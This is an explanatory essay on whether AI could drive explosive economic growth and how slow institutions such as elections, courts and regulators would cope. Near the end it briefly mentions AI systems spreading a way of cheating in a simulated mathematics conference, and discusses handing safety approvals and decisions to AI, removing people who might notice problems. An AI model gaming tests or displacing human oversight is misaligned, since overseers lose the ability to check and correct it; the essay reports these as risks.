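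This is because machines could then reproduce. If each machine builds one more every year, their number grows exponentially, doubling every year, so one machine becomes 32 after five years. If technology also improves, so that each machine builds one more in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, growth is hyper-exponential, and one machine becomes 720 after five years.

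Limited natural resources can keep growth from being hyper-exponential. If 5% of income goes to land and other fixed resources and the rest goes to machines, each 1% of technological progress supports 20% growth in output. Today, when about a third of income goes to machines and buildings, it supports about 1.5%. But if technology improves at a constant rate, output grows only exponentially in either case. For growth to be hyper-exponential, technology would have to improve faster and faster, so automated research would matter after all. Trammell and Korinek don't expect natural resources to impose a hard limit on growth soon, since people use energy less than a five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

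The number of machines may also grow quickly without equally fast growth in the goods and services people want. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still require human work. The number of machines then grows rapidly, while the slow improvement of human work holds back consumption.

### How strong are the objections?

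Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output in some year is at least 30% above its previous peak, which is less extreme than hyper-exponential growth. One of their arguments, which relies only on weak assumptions, is that if AI can replace workers in general, investment can increase every input to production. With r at 0.32 for the whole economy, growth then accelerates as long as doubling all the inputs raises output by more than about 60%, and economists usually expect output to double.

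They also calculate what a digital worker would cost. Hardware that matches a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saves about a fifth of its output could expand the digital workforce fast enough for 30% growth, even without further technological progress. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and AI that can do the work of an average employee. Many jobs also require a physical body, which the $15,000 does not include. 80,000 Hours cites a similar result from Epoch AI for general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each.

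Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, scarce inputs and people's preference for things made by other people. They thought many failed because nobody had calculated how much growth the supposed limit would still allow. They took regulation more seriously, but thought preventing explosive growth would generally require lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to defect. They considered widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century about as likely as not, but warned against putting much confidence in that estimate.

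The disagreement is mostly about whether machines will be able to do practically all work, as models that predict explosive growth usually assume.

### When AI improves at the wrong things

AI could become superhuman at AI research and remain a poor replacement for most workers, since the software loop needs only narrow abilities, not the broad ones that raise economic output. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the condition for broad abilities to accelerate is stricter, because it also depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. If each doubling also adds 10% less to broad abilities than the one before, broad abilities grow more and more slowly even though the software loop is accelerating.

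Progress could be very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old puzzles in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry while messier fields advance slowly. But narrow progress could suddenly become broad if an AI system optimized only for research benchmarks discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would help with almost everything.

### What the economic data show

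There is little sign so far that AI has sped up the whole economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated on 9 November that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. The figure is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the extra spending encouraged by the accompanying stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%.

Earlier figures looked much bigger. Fortune (2025) reported that investment in computing equipment and software made up 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. But Furman thought that without the AI boom, other sectors might have supplied about half of that growth, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

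The 0.3% and 0.6% come from a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Furman notes in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, partly because of its limitations. More importantly, the two figures measure spending on AI, not what AI accomplishes. Building a data centre adds to demand even if it is never switched on. Productivity is the important figure for the wider loop, and Furman calls the signs that it has increased "debatable and not large".

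Other evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with this. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and attributed the recent pickup in productivity to causes that probably predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that measured growth of about 2.5% no longer looks like a technology boom once adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

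Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that some researchers think firms are entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms spend time and money learning to use a technology, and the benefits come later. Weak productivity figures today don't rule this out, but they don't confirm it either, because a technology that never does much for productivity would also produce them.

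Output statistics also miss some benefits. Based on how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, one study estimated that the chatbots' value to users was well above the companies' revenue. The loop within AI companies can also run without faster economic growth, because investors already pay for more compute. So although the data are good evidence that the economy-wide loop was weak in 2026, we can't infer much from them about the loop within AI companies.

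### Elections, courts and habits

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of Forethought, estimated in 2025 that advanced AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. 80,000 Hours illustrates this by imagining that everything discovered in the twentieth century had been discovered between 1900 and 1910. Quantum physics, penicillin, computers, jet aircraft and DNA sequencing would all have come within two or three election cycles.

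If technology advanced ten times faster, elections would still come at the same intervals. A government with a four-year term would face 40 years' worth of new technology before voters could judge how it had coped. Lawmaking would also struggle to keep up. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. At ten times the pace, 33 years' worth of new technology would arrive during the same process.

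The same political procedure can take very different amounts of time. American states took about 100 days in 1971 to ratify the constitutional amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. The next amendment, on congressional pay, took 202 years. Most of the difference came from how many people cared and how far they already agreed, and faster research wouldn't necessarily change either.

Courts are also slow because a dispute has to arise before a judge can rule on it, and the harm may take years to appear. An AI system can read the case file in seconds, but it can't produce ten years of evidence about a product that came out last spring. Trust also takes time to build, because people judge a doctor, a bank or an AI adviser partly by how they have behaved over the years.

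Some parts of culture, such as slang and fashion, change quickly. Machines could speed up their production almost without limit, but people would still have limited attention. Someone who listens to music for two hours a day hears about 15,000 three-minute songs a year, whether the world produces a million new songs or a trillion. Better selection could improve those 15,000. Languages, religions and ideas about family life change more slowly, partly because children learn them from the adults around them.

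### Do institutions set the pace or fall behind?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on change in people and organisations than on capability. On this view, the effects of even a sudden advance would spread over many years because institutions change slowly.

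Cunningham and colleagues worry that laws, regulators and democratic procedures may not keep up with rapid change. Such change could also give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. One company or country could turn a small lead in technology into a very large lead in power. Faster change may also be harder to adjust to, as some economists think it was when Chinese imports displaced American factory workers faster than they could find other work.

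Slow institutions can delay a new technology or fall behind it, depending on whether it needs permission. Someone who wants to sell a drug, build a power line or open a data centre usually has to get approval first, so slow approval delays the technology. In the United States, local opposition has helped to cancel $85 billion of data centre projects in three years. By contrast, a company can often release software to millions of people before any regulator has looked at it, so a slow regulator delays only its own response.

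This suggests an acceleration would spread unevenly. It could be fastest in software, finance and online media, and much slower in medicine, housing and energy. Governments can also change which products need permission, so the pattern depends partly on political choices.

### What people would have to hand over

AI assistance alone would not speed up politics much. Suppose a law takes 40 months, including 8 for research and drafting. If AI did that part instantly, the law would still take 32 months. To pass it in 4 months, legislators would also have to let machines do most of the consulting, bargaining and deciding. Each citizen could give their views to an AI delegate, which would negotiate with millions of other delegates overnight. But the next round of laws would begin before most citizens could check what their delegate had conceded.

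Firms could hand decisions to AI more easily, because they can measure their profit and reverse a bad purchase. If AI systems chose suppliers, signed contracts and bought from one another, much of the economy could run without waiting for people to respond. Handing over safety approvals would remove another delay, but it would also remove the people who might notice problems.

Even after full automation, people might still want other people to do work where having a person involved is part of the point. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI as examples. Machines could make culture much faster if they made it for each other, as when a way of cheating spread through the simulated mathematics conference. But this would speed up human culture only to the extent that people chose to follow what the machines made.

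Competition could push people to hand over to AI decisions that they would rather keep. A company that waits a week for its managers' approval may lose to one that doesn't, and governments may feel the same pressure in a military crisis. The pressure on elections and courts is weaker, since people rarely leave a country for one whose parliament acts faster. In a democracy, the first transfer of such powers to AI would also have to follow existing procedures, which could take years.
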